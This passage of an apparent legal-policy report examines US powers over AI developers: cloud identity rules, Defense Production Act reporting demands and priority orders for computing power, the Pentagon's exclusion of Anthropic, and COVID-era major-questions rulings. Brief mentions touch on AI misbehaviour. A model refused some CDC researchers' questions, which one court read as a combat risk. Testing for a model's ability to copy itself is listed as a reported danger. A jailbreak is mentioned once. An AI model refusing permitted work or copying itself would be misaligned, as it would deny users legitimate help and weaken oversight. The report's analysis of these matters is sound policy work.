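A direct challenge would be difficult for the same reasons as a challenge to an export-control letter. The 2009 advice helps a challenger but doesn't settle the question, since an agency can change its interpretation of a statute. The pending bill doesn't prove that Congress withheld the power, either. A court would be most likely to intervene over installed chips, and it might leave the controls on new shipments in force.

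### What each route leaves uncovered

The 2024 proposal would require American cloud providers to identify foreign customers of any nationality, and the 2026 rule restricts some of those customers. The proposal would cover ordinary servers as well as AI chips, so a hacker renting ten servers in Virginia under a false name would at least have to get past an identity check. The 2026 rule would not affect him, because he is far below its threshold and National Law Review reads the rule as not covering data centres inside the United States. On that reading, a Chinese company can still rent thousands of H100s in Virginia.

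The 2026 rule applies to data centres that no American company owns if they use chips subject to the EAR. The proposal would have covered foreign companies only as resellers of American cloud services. An independent operator in Malaysia with its own Nvidia chips, the kind of business that emerged in response to the export controls, would have had no duties under it. The proposal also would not have stopped a Chinese laboratory from training a model unless Commerce separately restricted its account.

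If investigators traced a dangerous AI system to rented servers, they would first need to know who was paying for the servers. An American provider could tell them only what it had chosen to collect, perhaps an email address and a card number. For a foreign data centre, the exporter's records may show how the centre screens its customers, though not necessarily who they are. For the next step, BIS has one fast tool, the is-informed letter allowed by section 744.24. A letter could cut off a data centre's supply of new chips that day, but the chips already installed would keep running.

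## Reporting demands on AI developers under the Defense Production Act

Before officials can decide what to do about a dangerous AI system, they need to know what its developer has built, who has copies and what the company's own tests found. They can demand this information under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the President prioritize government orders, allocate materials and demand information from industry. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, the Act originally had seven parts, and Congress let four expire in 1953, including the one that allowed the government to requisition property. The power to demand information survived, and the Biden administration used it on AI developers for about a year.

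### What section 705 allows

Section 705 of the Act, reproduced in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, entitles the President to obtain information from "any person" by regulation, subpoena "or otherwise". He can require reports, make a company keep records, inspect its premises and take sworn testimony. The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer or enforce the Act. In 2003, Congress extended the power to cover studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

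The President must first issue regulations ensuring that a competent official defines the scope and purpose of each inquiry and that the government confirms no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data.

If a company ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. Wilful refusal is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is negligible for a large AI developer, so the risk of prison for its executives is the stronger deterrent.

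A company can ask for confidential treatment of the information it provides. The government may then not disclose it unless the President determines that withholding it would harm the national defense. An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces the same penalties as a company that refuses to answer.

BIS normally uses section 705 to survey the industries that supply the military. It asks manufacturers about their suppliers, capacity and costs so that the government can find bottlenecks before a war. The Commerce and War departments announced such a survey in November 2026, according to Newsroom America. They will ask roughly 500 manufacturers what is holding back additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing, in defense production.

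### What the 2023 order required

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models" (section 4.2(a)). The order defined these as broadly capable models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and could seriously threaten security, for example by making it easier to design biological weapons or by automating cyberattacks. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards.

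The companies had to report three kinds of information "on an ongoing basis":

- **Training plans:** what they were training or planned to train, and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers.
- **Security of the weights:** who owned and possessed a model's weights, and what physical and digital security protected them.
- **Test results:** how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful behaviour out of it, and what the company had done about the problems they found.

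The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on certain dangers, including help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and a model's ability to copy itself. The order did not require such tests, so a company that had not run any would have had no tests to report.

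Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The order's separate duties for cloud companies with foreign customers never took effect.

The Commerce Department was to define technical thresholds for the reports. Until it did, the reports covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences, such as DNA.

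### How much computing is 10^26 operations?

Training consists largely of multiplying and adding numbers, and the threshold counts all of these operations over the whole training run. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989.5 trillion of them per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose they reach 40 percent of their peak speed:

Operations per chip per day = 989.5 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.42 × 10^19

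Chip-days needed = 10^26 ÷ (3.42 × 10^19) ≈ 2.92 million

A company with 25,000 H100s would therefore cross the threshold after about 117 days, and one with 100,000 after about 29 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, either run would cost about $140 million. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, so a well-funded university group could afford to cross it, using 100 H100s for 29 days at a cost of about $140,000.

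The main threshold was high for its time. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The order was therefore aimed mostly at models companies had not yet built, which is why the duty to report plans mattered.

The number of operations used to train a model is easy to check, and a company can calculate it before training begins. But it doesn't measure how dangerous the model is. Better training methods let developers get the same abilities from fewer operations, so over time a growing number of dangerous models will fall below a fixed threshold unless someone lowers it.

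### What Commerce collected

The Commerce Department began requiring reports on time. On 26 January 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the department was using the DPA to require companies to report new large language models and share their safety data. The White House confirmed three days later that it had used the Act to compel reports from developers of the most powerful systems. BIS later called the exercise a pilot survey.

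Little is known about the companies' answers. The confidentiality rule protected trade secrets, but it also kept outsiders from finding out whether the reports were complete or had led officials to act. The government did not publicly say that it had intervened against any model because of the reports.

### The proposal for quarterly reports

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) next tried to make the survey permanent. On 11 September 2024 it published *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, a proposal to add AI to its regulations on industrial surveys. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains that "covered U.S. persons" would have had to report every quarter and answer the agency's follow-up questions.

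A company would have had to notify BIS if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a cluster above a set computing speed, or if it planned to do either within six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements on the Development, Acquisition or Possession* lists development activities, cybersecurity measures and red-team results among the subjects of the questions. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to meet the thresholds.

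Quarterly reports are better suited to supervising an industry than to responding to an emergency. A model could cause harm the day after a report, and the next report would not be due for three months. BIS could have asked questions in between, but a 30-day deadline for answers would have been of little use during an attack.

The public had until 11 October to comment. The period was short because section 709 of the Act exempts DPA regulations from the APA's rulemaking requirements, though it normally requires at least 30 days for comment. An official can issue a temporary regulation without a comment period if "urgent and compelling circumstances" make one impracticable. BIS didn't use this exception, and it had not issued a final rule when the administration left office, 101 days after comments closed.

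### 358 days of reporting

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, after it had been in force for 448 days. The reporting scheme had operated for at most 358 days, counting from the 90-day deadline.

Revoking Biden's order left the power behind it, Section 705, in force, and Commerce had authority to run industrial surveys long before the order. But the revocation removed the instruction to keep collecting reports, and on 23 January Trump ordered agencies to review everything they had done under the Biden order and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with his own AI policy. A final rule would not have protected the scheme for long, because the new administration could have declined to enforce it, as it did with the AI Diffusion Rule four months later.

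### Was it legal?

No court ruled on the reporting scheme, and any new demand would raise the same arguments about legality.

The government's case began with the 2003 sentence on industry studies. Military contractors use AI in weapons, intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software, so a study of the defense industry that left out AI would miss a growing part of it. Paul, Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data* notes that BIS presented its proposal as a way to support national security and the competitiveness of the defense industrial base. On this view, the military needs to know whether a model is safe, just as it needs to know whether the parts in its other equipment are reliable.

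The Act's definition of "national defense" also helps the government because it includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Presidents have used this breadth for other purposes. The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports that on 22 October 2026 Trump declared oil production and refining essential to national defense, which allows him to subsidize them under the Act. In *The Defense Production Act*, a critical essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) criticizes "an ever-expanding definition of national defense" under presidents of both parties. If oil refining qualifies, an AI model that the military uses probably would too.

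Critics replied that even if AI is part of the industrial base, Congress gave the President a power to study industry, and permanently supervising what laboratories may be building goes well beyond a survey every few years. The reports also did little to help administer the rest of the Act, which covers priority orders and production incentives. Officials wanted the test results mainly because they worried about public safety. A company could also invoke the major questions doctrine, because the government would be supervising a whole new technology.

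The government has a decent answer to the complaint about permanence, because section 705 mentions regulations, reports and record-keeping, none of which has to happen only once. The major-questions argument also seems weak against a duty to file reports that applies to perhaps 15 companies. It would become much stronger if BIS used the reports to decide which models a company could release, because nothing in section 705 allows that. The objection about purpose is more serious. Questions about bioweapons tests fit the phrase "capabilities of the United States industrial base" less well than questions about chip supplies or the theft of model weights, and BIS would have had to explain case by case how the answers related to defense production.

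A company could also rely on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. It would cite *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), in which a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that online businesses report on how their services might expose children to harmful content. The court held that the state was forcing companies to give opinions on a contested subject. An AI developer could similarly object to describing the dangers of its model.

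But much of what the 2023 order demanded was factual, such as the location of a cluster or the score on a test. The reports also went to the government in confidence. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit rejected an investment manager's compelled-speech claim partly because the regulator, not the public, would receive the information. If courts apply that reasoning to AI reporting, the government could probably defend demands for facts and existing test results. It would have more trouble defending an order that a company write an assessment of how its model might harm society.

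A company has more ways to challenge section 705 demands in court than it has to challenge export controls. The exemption in section 709 covers the APA's rulemaking provisions but not its chapter on judicial review, so a company can argue that a reporting regulation is arbitrary. It can also refuse to comply with a subpoena and object when the government asks a judge to enforce it. Refusing is risky because courts usually enforce an administrative subpoena if the agency has authority over the subject, the demand is reasonably definite and the information is relevant.

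### Is the Act still in force?

The DPA expires unless Congress renews it. In 2018 Congress extended it for six years, to 30 September 2025, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* record. Congress missed that deadline during a government shutdown and the Act lapsed. Congress has since renewed it for a few months at a time.

| Law extending the Act | New expiry date |
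|---|---|
| August 2018 | 30 September 2025 |
| *No law in force for about six weeks* | |
| November 2025 | 30 January 2026 |
| December 2025 | 30 September 2026 |
| September 2026 | 11 December 2026 |

Congress extended the Defense Production Act in November (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025) and again in December, as part of the annual defense authorization act (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). The latest extension is in H.R. 6500, a temporary spending law that the President signed on 2 September (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). The Congressional Record (2026) prints the clause that changes the Act's expiration date.

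The Act therefore lapsed in the autumn of 2025 but has been in force continuously since that November. Under the September law it runs until 11 December 2026, when general government funding also runs out. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) forecast that Congress would pass either a broad year-end package or another short extension of expiring programmes, but did not rule out a partial shutdown. Congress does not always renew the DPA in time. An earlier lapse, from October 1990 to August 1991, covered the entire air and ground war against Iraq.

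The Act is unclear about what happens to reporting demands if it lapses. Section 705 gives the President its powers while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", but the Act's expiry clause exempts only four provisions, and section 705 isn't one of them. The two texts can probably best be reconciled by letting officials continue to investigate matters that arose under the Act after it expires. A neighbouring section supports that reading by preserving prosecutions for earlier violations. A developer that ignored a valid demand on 10 December could thus still face prosecution in January, even if the Act had lapsed in between.

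A first demand sent during a lapse would be much easier to challenge, since almost none of the Act would still be in force for the government to administer. Agencies were cautious in the autumn of 2025. Inside Government Contracts reported that they could not make new DPA awards until Congress renewed the law, although contractors generally continued work that was already funded.

### A new demand in a crisis

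While the Act is in force, Commerce could send a developer a demand within days, without a new executive order or a declaration of national emergency. The Paperwork Reduction Act normally requires approval from the White House office that reviews regulations before an agency sends the same questions to ten or more companies, though it has an emergency procedure. Questions to a single developer don't need that approval.

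The June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 shows when a reporting demand would help. Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak Amazon's researchers had found. Section 705 covers "any person", so Commerce could have demanded the test records from Amazon as well as Anthropic. Officials would then have had the evidence in writing, and anyone who wilfully withheld records would have faced criminal penalties. Officials would still have needed people who could interpret the records within hours. Before making a demand, they would also have had to check whether CAISI, Commerce's own testing body, already had adequate data, because the Act forbids a demand if it does.

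A developer's answers could show that a model is dangerous, but section 705 does not let Commerce stop the model's training, block its release or take it offline. The developer could comply fully and keep serving customers while officials review the answers. Officials would have to use another power to restrict the model, for example by issuing an export-control letter. They could warn the public with the developer's confidential test results only if the President determined that keeping the results secret was harming the national defense.

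## Defense Production Act priority orders: from ventilators to computing power

Officials can use section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) to get a developer's test records, but not the chips they would need to run their own tests. To get chips, they could use Title I, which lets the President put government orders ahead of a supplier's other work. The Pentagon routinely places such orders. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate of about 300,000 a year, mostly for weapons and their components.

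### What a rated order obliges a supplier to do

Under section 101(a), the President can require a company to accept contracts that promote the national defense and to perform them before any others. He can also allocate "materials, services, and facilities". Employment contracts are exempt, so he can't use the Act to draft engineers. For most industrial goods and services, BIS administers both powers under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (2016).

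A rated order looks much like an ordinary purchase order. It must contain a rating, a specific delivery date, a signature and a sentence certifying it for national defense use. BIS's *Processing DPAS Rated Orders Flowchart* (2025) states that an order lacking any one of these is unrated, and that a supplier who treats it as rated has no protection against claims.

Priority orders are rated either DO or DX. According to *Subpart 11.6* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, DO orders take preference over unrated orders, and DX orders take preference over both. Only the Secretary of Defense or his deputy can give a programme the DX rating.

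A supplier must accept and fill a rated order regardless of its other commitments, with a few exceptions. It can't charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one, a ban already in the Code of Federal Regulations (2003). If it can't meet the delivery date, it must refuse that date and offer the earliest one it can meet, but a conflict with unrated orders doesn't justify refusing the date. It must also refuse a DO order that would delay a rated order it accepted earlier.

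Some refusals are optional, and these would matter most to AI companies. A supplier may turn down a rated order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, if the supplier doesn't provide the item or service, or if it makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.

The 2016 edition of the rules gave suppliers 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order. An emergency order can set a much shorter deadline, which the Code of Federal Regulations requires the agency to state in the order. Under BIS's 2014 revision, that deadline could be no shorter than six hours if the disaster had already happened and twelve if it was imminent.

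Customers who have to wait will want compensation, but section 707 of the Act protects a supplier from damages for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with a priority order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Courts have read this protection broadly. During the Vietnam War, McDonnell Douglas delivered dozens of airliners late to Eastern Air Lines because military work came first, and a jury awarded Eastern about $24.5 million. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), an appeals court threw out the award and held that even informal government requests for priority could excuse the delays.

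### Allocation orders and the civilian market

A rated order gets the government a place at the front of the queue. With an allocation order, it can control the queue. BIS's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014) set the procedures for these orders, which come in three types:

- **Set-aside:** a company must reserve capacity for rated orders it has not yet received.
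- **Directive:** a company must do something or refrain from it, for example stop making one product so that it can make another.
- **Allotment:** a programme or user may have no more than a stated quantity.

BIS may allocate only if rated orders can't meet the need or would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the ordinary economy. It should spread the burden fairly among suppliers.

Section 101(b) bars the government from using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless the President finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense. The President must also find that the government can't otherwise meet its defense needs for the material without disrupting the civilian market badly enough to cause appreciable hardship.

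### The pandemic orders

On 18 March 2020 President Trump made both findings for medical supplies and gave the Title I powers to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Nine days later he told HHS to use them on General Motors, which was already preparing to build ventilators with Ventec, a small manufacturer. On 8 April HHS signed a rated contract with General Motors for 30,000 ventilators at $489.4 million, or about $16,300 each, with 6,132 due by 1 June and the rest by the end of August.

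GM delivered its first ventilators on 17 April, three weeks after Trump's order. That was fast for a company that had never made one, but New York's hospitals had passed their first peak a few days earlier. GM completed the order on schedule at the end of the summer. By then HHS was cancelling parts of other ventilator contracts because the national stockpile, with nearly 120,000 machines, was full. The priority rating probably helped most with parts, since a ventilator has hundreds of them and GM's suppliers had to put its orders first.

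The government did issue an allocation order for masks. On 3 April Trump directed the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to keep scarce protective equipment in the country, and FEMA's temporary rule took effect four days later. Customs officers held export shipments of respirators, surgical masks and surgical gloves while FEMA decided whether to let them leave, redirect them to American buyers or purchase them itself. FEMA exempted some shipments, including many to Canada and Mexico, and extended the rule, with changes, until June 2021. Meanwhile the mask maker 3M agreed to import 166.5 million respirators over three months, mostly from its factory in China, which the US government had no power to commandeer.

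The best-known order of the period, which Trump signed on 28 April, had the least legal effect. It concerned meat and poultry plants, many of which had closed because of outbreaks among their workers. The order gave the Secretary of Agriculture the Title I powers, although news reports described it as an order to stay open. The Secretary wrote letters to the companies and to state governors but never issued a rated or allocation order to a plant. By the end of May, health departments had reported more than 16,000 infections and 86 deaths among meat and poultry workers. When workers' families sued Tyson Foods, the company tried to move the case to federal court by arguing that it had been acting on federal instructions. An appeals court rejected the argument in *Buljic v. Tyson Foods* (2021). An AI company that obeys a presidential speech or a social media post would be taking a similar risk.

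The government used priority ratings heavily for vaccines, and GAO counted 18 rated supply contracts for vaccine companies by December 2020. The ratings soon affected patients who needed other drugs. In December, Horizon Therapeutics announced that it would run short of its drug for a thyroid disease that can threaten sight, because its contract manufacturer had to give the production slots to COVID-19 vaccines. In June 2021 the government removed the ratings for three vaccine makers whose products Americans were not yet using, so that suppliers could serve other customers again.

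Priority orders could not overcome limits on production. GAO reported in September 2020 that some protective equipment and testing supplies were still scarce because domestic production was limited and global demand was high. A rating can move an order forward at an American factory, but it doesn't add manufacturing capacity or bind factories in other countries, such as Malaysia. Title III of the Act lets the government pay for new capacity, but this takes longer.

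### An order for 20,000 AI chips

Computing power is in some ways easier to commandeer than ventilators, because the chips already exist and a cloud provider can reassign them in hours. Suppose the government needs 20,000 accelerators, the specialized chips that run AI models, for 30 days. It might use them to test a dangerous model, or to run a safe one to find flaws in power-grid software before attackers do.

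Chip-hours = 20,000 × 24 × 30 = 14.4 million

Cost at $2 per chip-hour = $28.8 million

If the chips are H100s, that is roughly enough computing power to train GPT-4. The cost is small by federal standards, but a rated order is a purchase, so the agency must have the money.

The agency also needs a programme that qualifies as national defense. Searching for flaws in grid software should qualify easily under the Act's broad definition, but testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice probably would not.

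If the agency sends a DO-rated order to a cloud provider with 100,000 accelerators after an attack has begun, the provider may have as little as six hours to answer.

| Use of the provider's chips | Before the order | During the order |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 6,000 | 0 |
| Existing DO-rated contracts | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Unrated customers | 64,000 | 50,000 |
| The new order | 0 | 20,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 100,000 |

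The military customers keep their chips because their orders have the same rank and came first. The provider has to take 14,000 chips from unrated customers, and the rules leave it considerable freedom to choose which customers. It might take 10,000 from a start-up halfway through a 60-day training run. The start-up can save its progress and resume a month later, but a competitor may be ahead by then. The provider might take the other 4,000 from a software company whose product answers customers' questions, and that product would slow down the same day.

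The provider would do fairly well, because it receives its regular price from the government and section 707 shields it from the start-up's claim for breach of contract. The start-up would presumably not have to pay the $14.4 million for the missing month, but it would have trouble recovering anything for the delay. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steel company's entire output for the First World War, and a buyer with a valuable contract for some of that steel sought compensation. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract but had not taken it, and so owed the buyer nothing.

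A provider could object to an order on several grounds. If it rents chips only in small groups, it could argue that 20,000 connected chips are a service it doesn't supply. A company that reserves its clusters for its own models could cite the exception for own use, which may exempt some of the largest clusters in the country from these orders. Many providers also forbid customers to run hacking tools, and testing a dangerous model for hacking ability would break that rule. It is unclear whether such a rule is part of the "terms of sale" a buyer must meet, a question that also came up in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

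The provider's lawyers would also ask why the government didn't use its own machines, and a judge would expect an answer. El Capitan, the supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, has more than 43,000 accelerators. The Department of Energy bought it mainly for nuclear weapons work and might not want to interrupt that.

The order would get chips for the government, but officials would still need the model's weights from the developer and people who know how to test the model. Buying new chips would be a poor alternative, because factories in Taiwan make most of them and a rated order to Nvidia doesn't bind those factories.

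### Could the government take a developer's chips away?

Officials might also use the Act to stop a training run they thought was dangerous. They could try to issue an allocation order that barred a cloud provider from supplying the developer, or that required the developer to stop using its own cluster.

The Defense Production Act's text offers some support for using it to restrict access to computing power. Section 101(a) lets the President allocate facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense, and a directive can require a company to refrain from an activity. During the Korean War, federal officials limited how much copper and aluminium manufacturers could put into civilian goods. FEMA's mask rule stopped companies from exporting property they owned. Since "national defense" includes protecting critical infrastructure, the government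 could argue that keeping chips away from a model capable of attacking the grid directly promotes national defense.

However, all these orders kept a scarce good for a use the government considered more important. It diverted copper from saucepans to shells and kept masks for American nurses. An order to leave 50,000 chips idle wouldn't allocate them to anyone. The President would have to find that chips are scarce and that defense needs for them can't otherwise be met, which would be hard to claim while the confiscated chips sat unused. Government lawyers could try to avoid the finding by arguing that rented computing is a service, because section 101(b) requires the finding only for a "material". But the rule that allocation must not fall disproportionately on one company would still apply, and an order against a single developer would be about as disproportionate as possible.

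A developer would also point out that Congress let the Act's requisition power lapse, and would invoke the major questions doctrine against reading the Act to let the government stop AI development. A court could review the order under the Administrative Procedure Act, as it could a reporting demand. The developer would probably win if the order's only purpose was to deny it computing power.

The result is less certain if the government really needs the chips. Officials who order 20,000 accelerators for defensive work could ask the provider to take them from a laboratory the officials are worried about. The order would be lawful on its face, and the laboratory would have to prove that the defensive work was a pretext. The laboratory would get its chips back when the work ended and could rent others in the meantime.

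### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

Officials have threatened at least once to use the DPA to make an AI developer provide more. Intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked it to permit "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts what followed.

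At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He might instead invoke the DPA to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Hegseth never issued such an order, so no court has decided whether it would have been valid. The Pentagon would have had a reasonable argument if it wanted only the existing model. Anthropic already supplied that model, and Judge Rita Lin found that the usage policy was only a contractual limit that the company could not technically enforce on military systems. A rated order would therefore have changed the contract terms without changing the software. Anthropic could have replied that the two restrictions had been in every version of its Pentagon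 policy, which makes them look very much like regular terms of sale.

If the Pentagon wanted a model trained to do things Claude refuses to do, its case would have been much weaker, since Anthropic didn't supply such a product to anyone. The Act obliges a manufacturer to sell its ventilators to the government first, but does not obviously oblige it to design a different machine. Anthropic would probably also have argued that the First Amendment bars the government from making it write a different model.

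Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. The formal determination followed four days later, on 3 March, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department's components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

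Judge Lin thought the DPA threat undermined the designation, because using the Act would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security rather than a danger to it. A decent reply is that a military that depends on a supplier has more to fear from that supplier's refusal, so the same company can be both essential and risky. Thayer (2026), writing for an advocacy group close to the administration's view, argues similarly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor of critical AI creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. But that worry doesn't explain why a Pentagon official emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say they were "very close" to a contract.

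### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes that let the Pentagon exclude a supplier. Exclusions under each statute had to be challenged in a different court, and Anthropic sued in both on 9 March.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of a national security system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or otherwise manipulating information technology |
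| Where the company sued | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026 |

Judge Lin in California suspended all three measures with a preliminary injunction on 26 March, 27 days after Trump's post, and her August ruling blocked them permanently. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing that due process required. The designation also failed under the statute, which is aimed at saboteurs. The Pentagon's only justification was a four-page memorandum written after Trump and Hegseth made their announcements. It warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the government did not answer the company's evidence that it can't access a deployed model. By the summer the government had shifted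 to the concern that a future version might be sabotaged before delivery.

Hegseth's ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic had no statutory basis, because section 3252 covers only supplies for certain sensitive systems. Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers as Truman had in the steel case. The judge found that the company had not shown that Trump clearly lacked authority to tell federal agencies what to buy. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

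The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which gives an excluded company 60 days to petition that court (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). On 8 April the judges refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. This reasoning may be the most discouraging part of the litigation for an AI developer seeking an emergency injunction in a crisis.

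In September the same panel upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design by training it not to perform certain tasks. He read "manipulate" as not requiring a bad motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but considered them irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 Act, like section 3252, requires malicious intent, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains.

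The two courts also interpreted two incidents differently. Claude had refused to answer some researchers' questions at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and an Anthropic executive had reportedly questioned the model's use in a military operation. The D.C. Circuit treated both as reasonable grounds for fearing that the model might fail in combat. Judge Lin noted that the CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had helped fix the problem. She also found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon the company had no objection to the operation.

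Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under the majority's reading the Pentagon could presumably exclude any developer, not just Anthropic, if it reasonably feared that a refusal would disrupt its work. In a brief described by MeriTalk, 17 former security officials warned that developers would be less willing to build safeguards. The government responds that a soldier can't stop in the middle of an operation to find out why the software refused a request.

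On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that American companies would otherwise risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. By late November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case.

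Until it does, Anthropic remains excluded under one statute despite having won under the other. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to keep treating the exclusion as binding. Contractors can't use Claude for Pentagon work, but they can use it for other customers, and civilian agencies can still buy it.

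## How the Supreme Court limited emergency rules after COVID-19

If the Commerce Department used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to stop developers from training AI models, the developers would invoke the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress for agency decisions of vast economic or political significance. The Supreme Court gave the doctrine much of its present force in cases about COVID-19. Between August 2021 and January 2022, it ruled on three emergency measures that federal agencies had based on decades-old statutes, blocking two and letting the third take effect.

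### The eviction moratorium

In March 2020 Congress imposed a 120-day ban on evictions from housing with federal support, such as buildings with federally backed mortgages, but did not renew it in July. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, then issued its own ban, which the law firm Jackson & Campbell dates to 4 September. The CDC's ban covered rented homes nationwide, and a landlord who violated it risked a fine of up to $250,000 and a year in jail.

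The CDC relied on section 361(a) of the Public Health Service Act (42 U.S.C. 264(a)), which dates from 1944. It lets health officials issue regulations they judge necessary to stop communicable diseases from spreading between states. It then lists things they may do, such as fumigation, pest extermination and the destruction of infected animals, and ends with "other measures, as in his judgment may be necessary". The CDC reasoned that evicted tenants would move into more crowded housing and that some would carry the virus into another state.

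Landlords sued, and on 5 May 2021 a federal district court held that the statute did not cover evictions. But the judge suspended her judgment during the appeal, so the ban continued. On 29 June the Supreme Court refused, by five votes to four, to lift that suspension. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, one of the five, thought the ban was unlawful but voted to let it continue because it had only a few weeks left and officials could use the time to distribute rental aid. The ban expired on 31 July, and three days later the CDC imposed a slightly narrower one. The landlords returned to the Supreme Court on 20 August and had a ruling within six days, according to the docket on SCOTUSblog.

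The Court ended the CDC's ban on evictions by six votes to three in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021). It noted that the measures listed in the statute act on the disease itself, whereas a ban on evictions affects its spread only indirectly. Even if the text were ambiguous, the Court would have expected Congress to authorize such a large power clearly. The ban covered at least 80 percent of the country, and the Court took the nearly $50 billion that Congress had provided in rental aid as a rough measure of the ban's economic impact. The government could not name any limit on the CDC's power except that the agency must consider a measure necessary, and the Court asked whether the CDC could then also order free grocery deliveries for the sick.

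The justices accepted that the public had a strong interest in fighting the Delta variant, but they said that agencies may not act unlawfully even for a good purpose, citing the steel seizure case.

### The vaccine-or-test standard for workplaces

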